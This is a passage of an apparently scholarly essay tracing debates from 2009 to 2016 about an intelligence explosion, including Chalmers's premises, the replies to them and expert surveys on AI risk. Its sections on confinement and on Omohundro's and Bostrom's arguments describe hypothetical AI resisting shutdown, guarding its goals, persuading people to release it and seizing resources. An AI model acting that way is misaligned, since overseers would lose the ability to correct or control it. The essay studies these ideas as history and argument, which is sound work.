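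One of Fortnow's readers attempted the kind of argument the panel never published. If machine A can build machine B, the reader reasoned, then A can also simulate B and so do anything B can do, which means no machine could build a more intelligent one. The reader also saw that the proof does not account for time, since a person could in principle do a computer's arithmetic by hand, but not within a lifetime. The reader then imagined a series of computers, each a million times faster than the one before, where designing each new model takes a million times more work than designing the last.

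With those numbers, every generation takes equally long to design because the extra speed exactly cancels the extra work. In general, if speed grows by a factor *s* in each generation and design work by a factor *d*, the time per generation changes by a factor of *d*/*s*. If the first generation takes ten years to design and *d* is half of *s*, the next takes five years, then two and a half, and the whole series fits within twenty years, until some physical limit stops it. If *d* is larger than *s*, each generation takes longer than the last.

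A good argument against worrying about an intelligence explosion would have to show that the work needed to design each new system probably grows faster than the speed at which AI can do it, or that the first step is very far away. The panel's chairs had commented only on the pace of research so far. They published nothing on how hard later steps would be, which determines whether an explosion is possible at all.

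In 2018, two of the panellists, Grosz and Stone, did give a reason for doubting general AI, though they were defending a different study. They wrote that a "general purpose AI" that could make any device more intelligent "remains science fiction". They argued that people assume a machine able to drive a car should also be able to fold laundry, because people can do both. But the two tasks need very different algorithms, they wrote, and each AI application of the time relied on methods specific to its domain. The panel may well have heard a similar argument in 2009. It has held up poorly, since a single language model can now write software, translate and summarise legal documents, although folding laundry is still hard for robots.

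### Replies to the interim report

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the outreach proposal a year after the interim report. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as experts trying to soothe the public. He argued that neuroscience had shown the mind to have a physical basis, and that technology can eventually do anything physically possible. He therefore expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born. His conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because showing that such machines are physically possible doesn't show when they will be built.

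Hibbard largely agreed with the panel about control. He thought people might not have to fear losing control of machines, because the machines would serve their owners. He worried about everyone else, and foresaw mass unemployment, robot armies that keep dictators in power, and a society in which the rich buy larger artificial brains and use them to become richer, so that nobody else can rise. A person can thus reject the panel's doubts about superintelligence and still accept its doubts about loss of control, although the chairs expressed both in one sentence.

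Two more replies appeared beside the interim report when *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted it in 2012. In one, Itamar Arel warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He wanted researchers to ask how long people would have before they could no longer steer the development of intelligent machines, and whether anyone could keep the technology from hostile groups. He also expected neuroscience to help, and named deep learning as a product of recent work in that field. Deep learning later did more than any other method to end the disappointment the panel had described.

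Vernor Vinge was gentler, even though the panel had doubted the Singularity, the idea for which he was best known. He listed only points of agreement and did not defend the idea. He agreed with the panel on collaboration between people and machines, and also that AI research is one part of a much larger undertaking, because demand for better computing, communication and automation comes from almost everywhere. He then contrasted the Singularity with climate change, writing that talk about the Singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster. He added that "no one need cry in the wilderness", since more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons".

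Vinge, one of the outsiders whom AAAI had cited, was relaxed about public concern and thought the conversation should simply continue. His reply weakens the idea that people outside the field were alarmed while scientists within it were calm. His first point is less comforting than it sounds, because if the demand comes from everywhere, AI researchers cannot slow progress much by agreeing on guidelines among themselves.

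### What the panel's scepticism can prove

The panel's judgement is weak evidence about the risk itself. A researcher who put the chance of a large-scale loss of control this century at one in twenty could have accepted the phrase "overall skepticism", and so could one who put it at one in a million. The first estimate would justify a large research programme, while the second might justify none. Without votes, probabilities or dates, nobody can tell which estimate was closer to the panel's view, or how many members sided with McAllester. The 25 panellists had also talked to one another for months before the chairs summarised their views, so their judgements were not independent.

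It is also unclear how far expertise in AI extends to forecasts of this kind. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about technological change, and only secondarily about the technologies. For example, McAllester and Fortnow were both computer scientists, and their disagreement depended on whether the human mind is a kind of computer. If this argument is right, the panellists had less authority on the Singularity than on speech recognition or planning, and the same limit applies to the people who were warning about it.

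The panel is much better evidence about opinion within the profession. In 2009 a group of leading AI researchers, few of them with company jobs, thought radical outcomes unlikely and wanted to say so publicly. The AI establishment was plainly not promoting fear of its own work. It is harder to judge whether commercial interests made the panel calmer. Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher, admitted to mixed feelings. Mitchell, an academic, had thought the predictions of Joy and Kurzweil far off, and McAllester, another academic, was hoping for a chain reaction. The company employee was not the least worried in this very small sample, so it does not support the idea that commercial interests had a calming effect.

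The panel may have leaned towards reassurance to protect the profession's reputation. Horvitz's stated motive and the outreach proposal both fit this explanation, as does a 2014 memo in which he wrote that anxieties about AI "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted" and asked whether fear of losing control might slow or shut down important research. But in the same memo he asked how a loss of control could come about and what research would make it less likely. He also would probably not have talked to a national newspaper about high-security laboratories if his main aim had been to calm the public.

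The simpler explanation is that the panellists expected progress to stay slow because it had been slow for decades. Some of them held this view for years. The Future of Life Institute reported that Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at Baidu, did not want to spend time on human-level AI because it was so distant. He thought another "AI winter", a period in which research stalls for years or decades, was likely. The panel was right about the short term, since no intelligence explosion occurred in the next few years.

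Slow progress was a poorer guide to the longer term. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was not on the panel, once held that superhuman AI was possible but might be thousands of years away. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning that he could not tell whether it would take tens, hundreds or thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, he later conceded that he should have taken seriously the prospect of civilisation-altering AI within a decade. But unlike the chairs, he had at least made the uncertainty explicit.

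The disappointing pace of research is enough to explain the panel's scepticism, but it does not fully explain the plan to reassure the public before the definitions were settled. Concern for the profession's standing probably contributed to that plan. If it also influenced the summary's wording, the summary should show less disagreement than there was in the discussion, and McAllester's email and Horvitz's later slides both suggest that it does. The slides are the weaker evidence, because by 2016 deep learning had made confident scepticism harder to defend, and Horvitz may have remembered more disagreement than there had been.

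## Chalmers's argument of 2010 and the replies to it

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, took up the question of whether each round of machine self-improvement would be harder than the last, on which the AAAI panel had published no argument a year earlier. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) broke Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers was not replying to the panel, whose report does not appear in his bibliography. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper and later ran 26 commentaries on it.

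### An invitation from campaigners

Chalmers worked at the Australian National University, which lists the paper among its research. His acknowledgements name no funder, but he says an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York spurred him to think further about the subject. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that was already campaigning on the dangers of advanced AI, ran the summits. Chalmers also thanks two of its staff, Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, for comments.

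In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recalls that he was already thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He argued on Australian television in 1996 that one was possible. A year later he came across the word "singularity" on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to co-found the Singularity Institute. No AI company had any visible part in the 2010 paper, but campaigners provided the occasion for it and its first audience.

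Chalmers gave the talk at West Point, Delhi and Oxford, among other places. He still called himself "an amateur" on these topics when he announced the paper, in a post that Integral Options (2010) copied. A writer at the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) heard him in New York and concluded that his problem was reading "too much science fiction". The symposium's guest editor, Awret (2012), writes in *Introduction* that the commentaries came out of a conversation at a party in Tucson, at the end of a 2010 conference on consciousness.

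### Three premises and their defeaters

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. Greater-than-human AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be human-level AI, before long, absent defeaters.
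2. If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI, soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence, soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence, before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be trivially true. If machines lacked the ability to design better machines, for example, the argument would be wrong.

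Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might not want to build such systems, or governments might forbid them. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent the technology, because a foreign power might then get it first.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Part of Fortnow's objection to McAllester had been that machines can never have human self-awareness. Chalmers avoids that dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system that produced superintelligent results would transform the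 world whether or not it was conscious.

Chalmers was cautious about dates. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He also accepted that every approach to AI had proved harder than its pioneers expected. The panel's chairs could have agreed with all of this, but slow progress does little to weaken his argument, which allows for AI taking centuries to arrive.

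### Why the method must be extendible

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible in this sense. Simulating a brain has a similar weakness, because past a certain point a more accurate simulation only copies the same mind more faithfully. If every route to human-level AI had this limit, AI would not advance beyond human level.

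Machine learning looks like a route that can be extended. Researchers whose learning algorithm had reached human level could improve the algorithm or train the system for longer, and would probably get something better. Chalmers thinks that even a route that cannot be extended would help people find one that can. For instance, simulated brains running on fast hardware could do the research.

An extendible method is enough for one step beyond human level. Superintelligence takes many steps, and for these Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

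Suppose that the first greater-than-human AI scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, and that superintelligence means a hundred times as much, or 10,000. Under the proportionality thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers also describes how this could fail, with a 10% gain leading to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares these two cases with one in between, where the gain is 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%).

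| Gain per generation | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | After 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 110 | 121 | 133 | 259 | 10,672 |
| 10%, shrinking slowly | 110 | 116 | 119 | 133 | 155 |
| 10%, halving each time | 110 | 116 | 118 | 121 | 121 |

With steady gains, the 49th generation reaches superintelligence. If the gains halve each time, intelligence never exceeds about 121. The middle case has no ceiling but would need roughly 60 billion billion generations to reach 10,000, so even gently diminishing returns can rule out an explosion in practice. All three cases begin with the same 10% gain, so an observer could not tell them apart from the first generation.

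Chalmers briefly defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. He adds that even if returns diminished, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

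The Turing example is weak evidence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that it is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find. He notes that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips only by using vastly more labour and money.

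Machines that could do research would add to the available labour, so that history is less damaging to Chalmers's argument than it first appears. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already allow for falling productivity. But Chalmers had very little evidence that the extra labour would outpace the growing difficulty of research.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley tested Chalmers's reasoning with a parallel argument about teaching. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teachers can train other teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would probably bring diminishing returns. He thought AI design might escape these limits. Still, the two arguments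 have the same form, so a person who finds the teaching argument silly needs a specific reason to accept the one about AI.

Another early doubt came from the philosopher Ned Block, who suggested that human intelligence may be a disparate "bag of tricks" that will not explode, as Philosophy of Brains' *The Singularity, Again* reported. One version of the argument in Chalmers's paper does not rely on general intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that rises with the first. If each system can build another whose programming ability is greater by at least a fixed factor *δ*, with *δ* above 1, programming ability grows at least as fast as *δ*ⁿ over *n* generations. Chalmers regarded how strongly such abilities are linked as an open question. He found a link to the capacity for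 doing science more plausible than a link to the capacity for being happy.

### The symposium of 2012

By Chalmers's rough count, four of the 26 commentaries endorsed the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely, and eleven more leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. He classed eight of the commentators as AI researchers, and six of them were in the first two groups.

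This does not show a reversal of the panel's "overall skepticism", because the samples are not comparable. Awret invited some of the commentaries and received others as submissions, and people who find an idea absurd seldom write papers about it. Belief in an intelligence explosion also did not imply fear of one, since the four included Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the Singularity.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, disputed the third premise. According to Chalmers, McDermott argued that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. The last row of the table shows such a series. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as exceeding the one before by at least a fixed amount, which does not happen in such a series. His reply was logically correct, but the definition cannot guarantee that machines will keep improving by that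 much.

McDermott also doubted that any method of building AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the second premise needs only a small extension, and that later systems would be intelligent enough to devise new methods. He was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that his whole argument might depend on it. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, did touch on it. According to Awret's summary, he argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design.

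Chalmers changed his position most in response to Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who were sympathetic to his conclusion but objected to his argument from evolution. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, any beings who asked how hard it was to evolve would be living on a planet where it had happened. The fact that evolution produced humans is therefore poor evidence that producing intelligence is easy. Shulman and Bostrom thought that other evidence, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, could partly restore the argument. Chalmers agreed, but he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested the first premise mainly on brain simulation.

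The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since ordinary growth would produce the same result anyway. IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and culture and the economy were developing too. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. He conceded that economic and cultural growth was more powerful, but saw no reason to expect it to speed up enough.

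Two commentators thought the subject a poor use of attention. McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another matters more. He wrote that if there were even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. Dennett was not persuaded, and in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015) he compared the idea to a scare story with "a certain scientific plausibility" and a frightening punch line. Academics were already complaining, then, that the subject was a distraction, as critics of AI companies do now.

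### Values and confinement

Chalmers took no position on whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He thought the outcome would depend largely on what the machines valued, and that they could be dangerous without being hostile. He wrote that if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

Chalmers preferred to start from simulated or enhanced human brains, whose values people at least understand. Failing that, he thought designers should try to build in a concern for human survival and well-being. They could write such values directly into a conventional program. They would have less control over a system that learns or evolves, because they could set only its starting point and the process that shapes it. Every generation of systems would have to pass the values on intact to the next.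 Yudkowsky wanted a mathematical proof that this would happen. Chalmers considered such a proof a worthy ideal but doubted that the first systems would come with one. He suggested making early systems averse to creating successors, which would give people time to study each generation before allowing the next.

He also proposed confinement, developing AI inside a simulated world from which it cannot act on the real one. Perfect confinement is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that nobody can observe is useless. Once people observe it, it can influence them, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade them to release it. Designers would therefore also have to keep information about people from reaching the system. Chalmers expected confinement to fail against a superintelligence, but thought it could still give researchers time to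 examine weaker systems in relative safety.

Three of the commentators offered alternatives or amendments. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who analysed confinement in detail, held that people should never release a confined AI, even one they had reason to think benign. Chalmers disagreed because somebody would probably build an unconfined system eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign. Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would stop anyone from building a more advanced one until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready somebody would probably have a more intelligent ordinary AI.

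Hanson trusted law more than values. He argued that older generations have always worried about how younger ones will treat them, and that contracts such as pensions help settle this. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer machines far more powerful than themselves, or that such machines would have much reason to respect human law. He cited what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones.

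### Different goals, shared subgoals

Chalmers's warning about neutral values has a gap, because a machine that is indifferent to people might leave them alone. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose work Chalmers cites, had already given a reason to expect otherwise. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them.

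His example, in a talk at the University of Memphis in March 2008, was a robot built only to play chess. If it were sufficiently capable, it would try to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also try to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and nothing in its goal would make it care whom it hurt. It would protect that goal too, because a future version with a different goal would play less chess.

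Omohundro drew on economics to explain why such systems would come to pursue their goals consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. In the limit it would behave as if it were maximising a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how desirable it is. He allowed for exceptions. Shulman had pointed out to him that a system might deter rivals by adding a taste for revenge to its goals and letting the rivals know.

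Omohundro had a commercial interest in the field. In a 2007 talk he said that Self-Aware Systems, the company he had founded, was working on self-improving AI. He was also on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, as he mentioned in *The Singularity Summit 2007*. He presented an earlier version of the argument at that summit, in San Francisco, and gave a related talk at Stanford the following month. He put the summit audience at about 1,000, while Bailey (2007) put it at 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* A year and a half before the AAAI panel met, then, he was warning about the kind of system his own company was developing, on a platform that campaigners had provided. This is a small-scale precedent for what critics now say of the frontier labs. But Omohundro's remedy was careful design, and he did not ask for rules that might have kept out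 competitors.

Bostrom had no such company. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, part of a research school endowed by the technology writer James Martin, and had been publishing on superintelligence since 1998. *The Superintelligent Will*, which appeared in the academic journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, made two separate claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. A superintelligence whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi could therefore have reason to take over resources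 that people need and to remove anyone who might interfere. The research-priorities document of 2015 drew on this argument.

One objection is that intelligence and goals may not be independent. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral, whereas David Hume thought that reason does not determine a person's ultimate aims. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, a superintelligence might reject a goal such as endless chess and refuse to harm people for the sake of it. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but could not be certain. Thorstad adds that better moral reasoning would undermine Bostrom's two claims only in a machine that was also motivated to act on it; people often fail to do what they know they ought to do.

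## Surveys of expert opinion, 2008 to 2014

Bostrom also tried to find out how many experts shared his worry. Between 2008 and 2013, he and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran three surveys that included questions about harm from advanced AI. A separate team ran a fourth at a conference in Washington. Many respondents thought the probability of a catastrophe was low but far from negligible. However, most of them had chosen to attend a meeting on a related subject, and most of the leading AI researchers Bostrom contacted did not reply.

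Computer scientists had answered a similar question decades earlier. In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines ultimately taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie gave few details, but the poll is good evidence that some people in the field took the possibility seriously almost forty years before DeepMind was founded.

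### Polls at three conferences

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The topics included nuclear terrorism, asteroids, pandemics and nanotechnology, so many of the participants were probably not AI specialists. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% for superintelligent AI and 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, compared with 4% for all wars, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

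Many participants apparently believed that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. The median estimate of the probability that AI would kill at least a million people was 10%, and it was 5% both for at least a billion deaths and for extinction. For wars, the corresponding estimates were 98%, 30% and 4%.

Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people replied. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the published medians may be too high. They also warned that people tend to give higher estimates when someone breaks a danger down into specific types.

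The second survey took place in March 2009, a month after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person instead of skill at one task. Eleven participants were academics, six of them doctoral students. Five worked for information technology organisations or major corporations, and three led research at independent AI organisations. The other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney.

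The main questions were about dates. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person. The team also asked how likely the outcome was to be bad for humanity if the first machine to pass came from an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit. The answers varied widely, and four people put the chance above 60% whoever built the machine. Some respondents were more afraid of the AI itself and others of the people who would control it, so a high figure did not always reflect fear of losing control of the AI.

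One of the survey's organisers, Ben Goertzel, had a commercial interest. He listed the AI company Novamente as his affiliation in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). The survey's conclusion that human-level AI might be near, and deserved to be taken seriously, was convenient for a company trying to build it. But the respondents doubted that an extra $100 billion a year would speed up the work much, and several thought it would slow progress. Goertzel and his co-authors pointed out that the respondents were the people who stood to gain most from such funding.

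The sample was a more serious problem than the organiser's company. In *AGI-09 Survey*, AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that collects and conducts such surveys, judges the participants "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about the timing of human-level AI.

The Oxford institute ran another poll at its own conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. It defines human-level machine intelligence as a system able to replace people in almost any kind of mental work, even work that calls for social skills, common sense or creativity in science. The median respondent put a 10% chance on its arrival by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

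Respondents also divided a total probability of 100% among five possible consequences, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The two extremes received the most weight because many individuals gave high probabilities to both, not because respondents were split between optimists and pessimists. Answers about who would build the first such machine showed no statistically significant difference between industry, academia and the military. In 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding, even people with a strong interest in the subject did not see building such a machine as mainly a corporate project.

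Sandberg and Bostrom called their survey an informal poll of "an already self-selected group". They found no significant difference between the views of philosophers, AI researchers and others on the outcome, but with 35 people they could have detected only a very large difference.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The largest survey of the period tried to reach beyond conference audiences. Vincent Müller, a philosopher at Oxford and at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, worked on it with Bostrom in 2012 and 2013. They invited four groups:

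- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised
- participants in two conferences on AGI held in Oxford in December 2012
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing. They then asked respondents to assume that it would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of its arrival. Respondents also assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to five possible long-run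 effects on humanity.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean chance of an "on balance bad" effect | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" effect (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
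| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 13% | 18% |

The groups roughly agreed about timing but disagreed about danger. People from the AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. They also supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so they had a large effect on the paper's headline figure, given in its abstract, of about a one in three chance that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. Among only the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, that figure falls to about 20%, and the mean probability of existential catastrophe falls to about 7%.

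These percentages are also conditional on the machine existing. Someone who sees a 30% chance of high-level machine intelligence this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, would answer 10%, even though they see only a 3% chance of a catastrophe from that cause this century. Müller and Bostrom presented the answers to the last question as views on the impact of superintelligence, but the question was about high-level machine intelligence. A respondent could have expected a bad effect from mass unemployment without believing in superintelligence.

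The three Oxford papers do not name a funder. Philosophers and other academics at a university institute ran the surveys, and no AI company appears among the organisers. The organisers did have a different kind of stake, because Bostrom had argued for years that superintelligence could be dangerous and was collecting the last set of results for his own book on the subject.

### Who did not reply

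The conference polls share a weakness with the symposium on Chalmers's paper, because people who think the subject absurd tend to stay away. A poll of attendees can show what they believe, but it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Choosing the 100 most-cited authors by a fixed rule avoids this bias in who is asked, but it returns in who answers, because responding was voluntary.

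Müller and Bostrom wrote in their letter to the 100 most-cited authors that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but 71 of the 100 did not reply. The wording of the letter may have contributed to the low response. Müller and Bostrom had coined a new term for their questions to avoid associating the survey with a particular camp, but they told recipients that the answers would appear in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

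Missing replies leave a wide range of possible results. Suppose that 29 of 100 people answer a survey and a share *s* of them expects a bad outcome. The share in the whole group is then at least 0.29*s*, if none of the other 71 people expects a bad outcome, and at most 0.29*s* + 0.71, if they all do. If half of those who answered expect a bad outcome, the share in the whole group could be anywhere from 14.5% to 85.5%. The range is 71 percentage points wide for any value of *s*.

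The most-cited authors who replied gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8%. Even if all 71 who did not reply had put it at zero, the mean for all 100 would still be about 2.3%. Non-response could therefore have greatly inflated the survey's estimate of concern among leading researchers, but it could not account for all of it.

Müller and Bostrom tried to check for non-response bias. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 17 of them most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two most-cited authors among the three expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues had, which did not support the worry that sceptics had stayed away. But Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three people were too few for a confident judgement, and they compared only the dates, not the estimates of harm.

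At least one person refused to respond because he was a sceptic. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures.

### Did the surveys contradict the 2009 panel?

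These results are more compatible than they seem with the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The fairest comparison is with the most-cited authors, who were mostly senior technical researchers like the panellists. They too were sceptical about a sudden intelligence explosion, with a median estimate of a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Their mean estimate of an 8% chance of existential catastrophe, assuming that the machine exists, is also compatible with the "low likelihood" that the panel's chairs had in mind.

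These authors were less sceptical about superintelligence itself, and gave it an even chance of arriving within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. The panel's chairs had not said whether their doubts extended to such a gradual development. But the survey does conflict with the panel's "overall comfort", since few people would be comfortable with an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe.

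An older poll, taken in 2006 at a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, is a better guide to what the wider profession thought when the panel met. The organisers asked an audience that included many prominent AI researchers how soon machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said it would never happen. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 7 of 170 respondents said there would never be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The Dartmouth question set a higher standard, since "every other aspect" of intelligence is more than most professions require, but so large a gap probably also reflects differences in who was surveyed. The panel's scepticism was typical of the profession in those years, unlike the views of the conference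 audiences that Müller and Bostrom polled.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, one of the 2009 panellists and by 2016 chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, challenged Bostrom's surveys with one of his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies (41%). Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

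Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Bostrom had asked about harm, and according to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad effect.

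They added that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being close. He had written in his book that the survey medians put too little probability on late dates. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two other advocates of research on AI risk also expected high-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted the research to begin early because they thought it would take decades.

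Dafoe and Russell were right that asking when superintelligence will arrive cannot measure how much respondents fear it. They went too far in calling Etzioni's results "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's, because a quarter of the fellows thought superintelligence would never arrive. Superintelligence is a more demanding standard than high-level machine intelligence, which may explain part of the difference. But the fellows' answers also suggest that Bostrom's samples contained too few outright doubters. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but defended the value of his data.

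### Expert opinion since 2023

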